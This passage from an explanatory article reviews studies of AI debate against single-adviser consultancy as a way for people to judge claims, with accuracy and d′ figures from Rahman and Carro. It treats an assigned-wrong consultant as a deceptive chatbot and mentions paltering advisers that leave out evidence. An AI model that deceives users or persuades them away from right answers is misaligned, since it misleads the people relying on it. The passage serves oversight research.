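Chatbots that ask questions may teach more than those that give answers. When the chatbot asked guiding questions, participants tended to do better on fake items afterwards (a correlation of 0.29), but not during the conversation (−0.18). The researchers looked at many conversational strategies, so one such correlation could easily have arisen by chance.

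### One adviser or two

A second AI can challenge the first during the conversation. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In a debate, two systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. A consultant assigned a wrong answer is a deceptive chatbot, so these experiments also measure how well an opposing AI protects people from deception.

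Michael and colleagues (2023) found that judges did better with debate than with consultancy when the advisers had read a text that the judge could not see. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of the judges' errors in those consultancies to the human consultant obscuring the relevant evidence. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate substantially helped human judges in a similar setting, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 study in which judges agreed more often with stronger AI consultants and became less accurate as a result.

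An opponent who has read the text can quote passages that the judge, who hasn't read it, doesn't know to ask about. An opponent could also point out what a paltering chatbot has left out.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19, such as how well homemade masks work compared with surgical ones. The 68 participants were split evenly between people with mainstream views on the pandemic and people with sceptical ones. They judged a claim before and after three rounds with either two opposing GPT-4o advisers (debate) or a single one (consultancy). Participants could question the advisers, which could cite reference sources. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a consultancy.

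Rahman and colleagues report enough detail to calculate how often people agreed with right and wrong advisers. The "before" rows show how often people's first answers happened to match the adviser's position.

| Format and stage | Agreed with a right adviser | Agreed with a wrong adviser | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy, before | 61.9% | 39.1% | 0.58 | −0.01 |
| Consultancy, after | 83.9% | 62.6% | 0.67 | −0.66 |
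| Debate, before | 63.2% | 36.8% | 0.67 | 0 |
| Debate, after | 70.1% | 29.9% | 1.05 | 0 |

The single adviser made people much readier to agree but hardly any better at telling true claims from false ones. Debate improved their discrimination. It also removed the general tendency to agree, because believing one debater means rejecting the other, so c is zero by design. (These d′ values aren't directly comparable with the one from the detective game, which came from a different formula.)

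Debate helped mainly by keeping people from abandoning right answers. Among people who began with less than 40% confidence in a right answer, 11.8% abandoned it after a debate and 40.7% after a consultancy. Among those who began with more than 70% confidence, the figures were 13.1% and 26.7%. People who began with a wrong answer corrected it about equally often in both formats.

People's confidence was also more realistic after a debate than after a consultancy. Rahman and colleagues measured it with the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, so a lower score is better. The score was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Stating 50% confidence every time would have scored 0.25, which is better than people did after consultancy.

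People with sceptical views of the pandemic were 4.7 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, but this difference could be due to chance. The gain for people with mainstream views was 15.2 points.

### A newer test on unfamiliar subjects

Carro and colleagues used a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and subjects that few participants knew, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The study had 507 participants across five conditions. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate or took part in a consultancy, and chose again. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant improvement. Consultancy made people more confident, but their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

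Debate raised d′, on the scale used in the table, from −0.44 to 0.38. The first value is negative because, before the debate, people chose the wrong statement more often than the right one. The researchers had deliberately recruited about equal numbers of people with correct and mistaken general beliefs about each subject.

Debate seems to have corrected some mistaken beliefs, but the experiment was too small to show that it made people good judges of these subjects. The percentages imply about 92 people in the debate group, and 53 right answers out of 92 is not reliably better than guessing. The nine-point gap between debate and consultancy afterwards has a margin of error of about 15 points.

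Combining several people's judgements after a debate looked more promising. When the researchers pooled participants' answers and gave more weight to confident ones, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussing the debate with other participants brought no further improvement. Confidence was a useful guide to accuracy, because participants who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all participants.

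### When an opponent doesn't help

Debate helps less when the advisers know nothing that the judge doesn't. Carro and colleagues describe earlier work in which short debates failed to help people answer questions about long texts. In other studies with AI judges, debate gave no consistent advantage over answering directly when the debaters had no extra information. Among Carro and colleagues' own AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose with debate from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

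A skilled opponent can also argue people out of a right answer, which matters more when the first adviser is usually right. Suppose a chatbot is right about 90% of claims, and users follow its right and wrong verdicts as often as Rahman and colleagues' participants did. They would be right 79% of the time, compared with 70% after a debate. On these assumptions, debate improves accuracy only when the single chatbot is right less than about 70% of the time. This threshold is rough because users might follow a more reliable chatbot more or less closely than those participants did.

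The experiments also ensured that one of the two debaters defended the right answer. Outside the laboratory, someone who asks two chatbots may get the same common mistake from both, just as a web search could confirm the wrong answer about the elephants.
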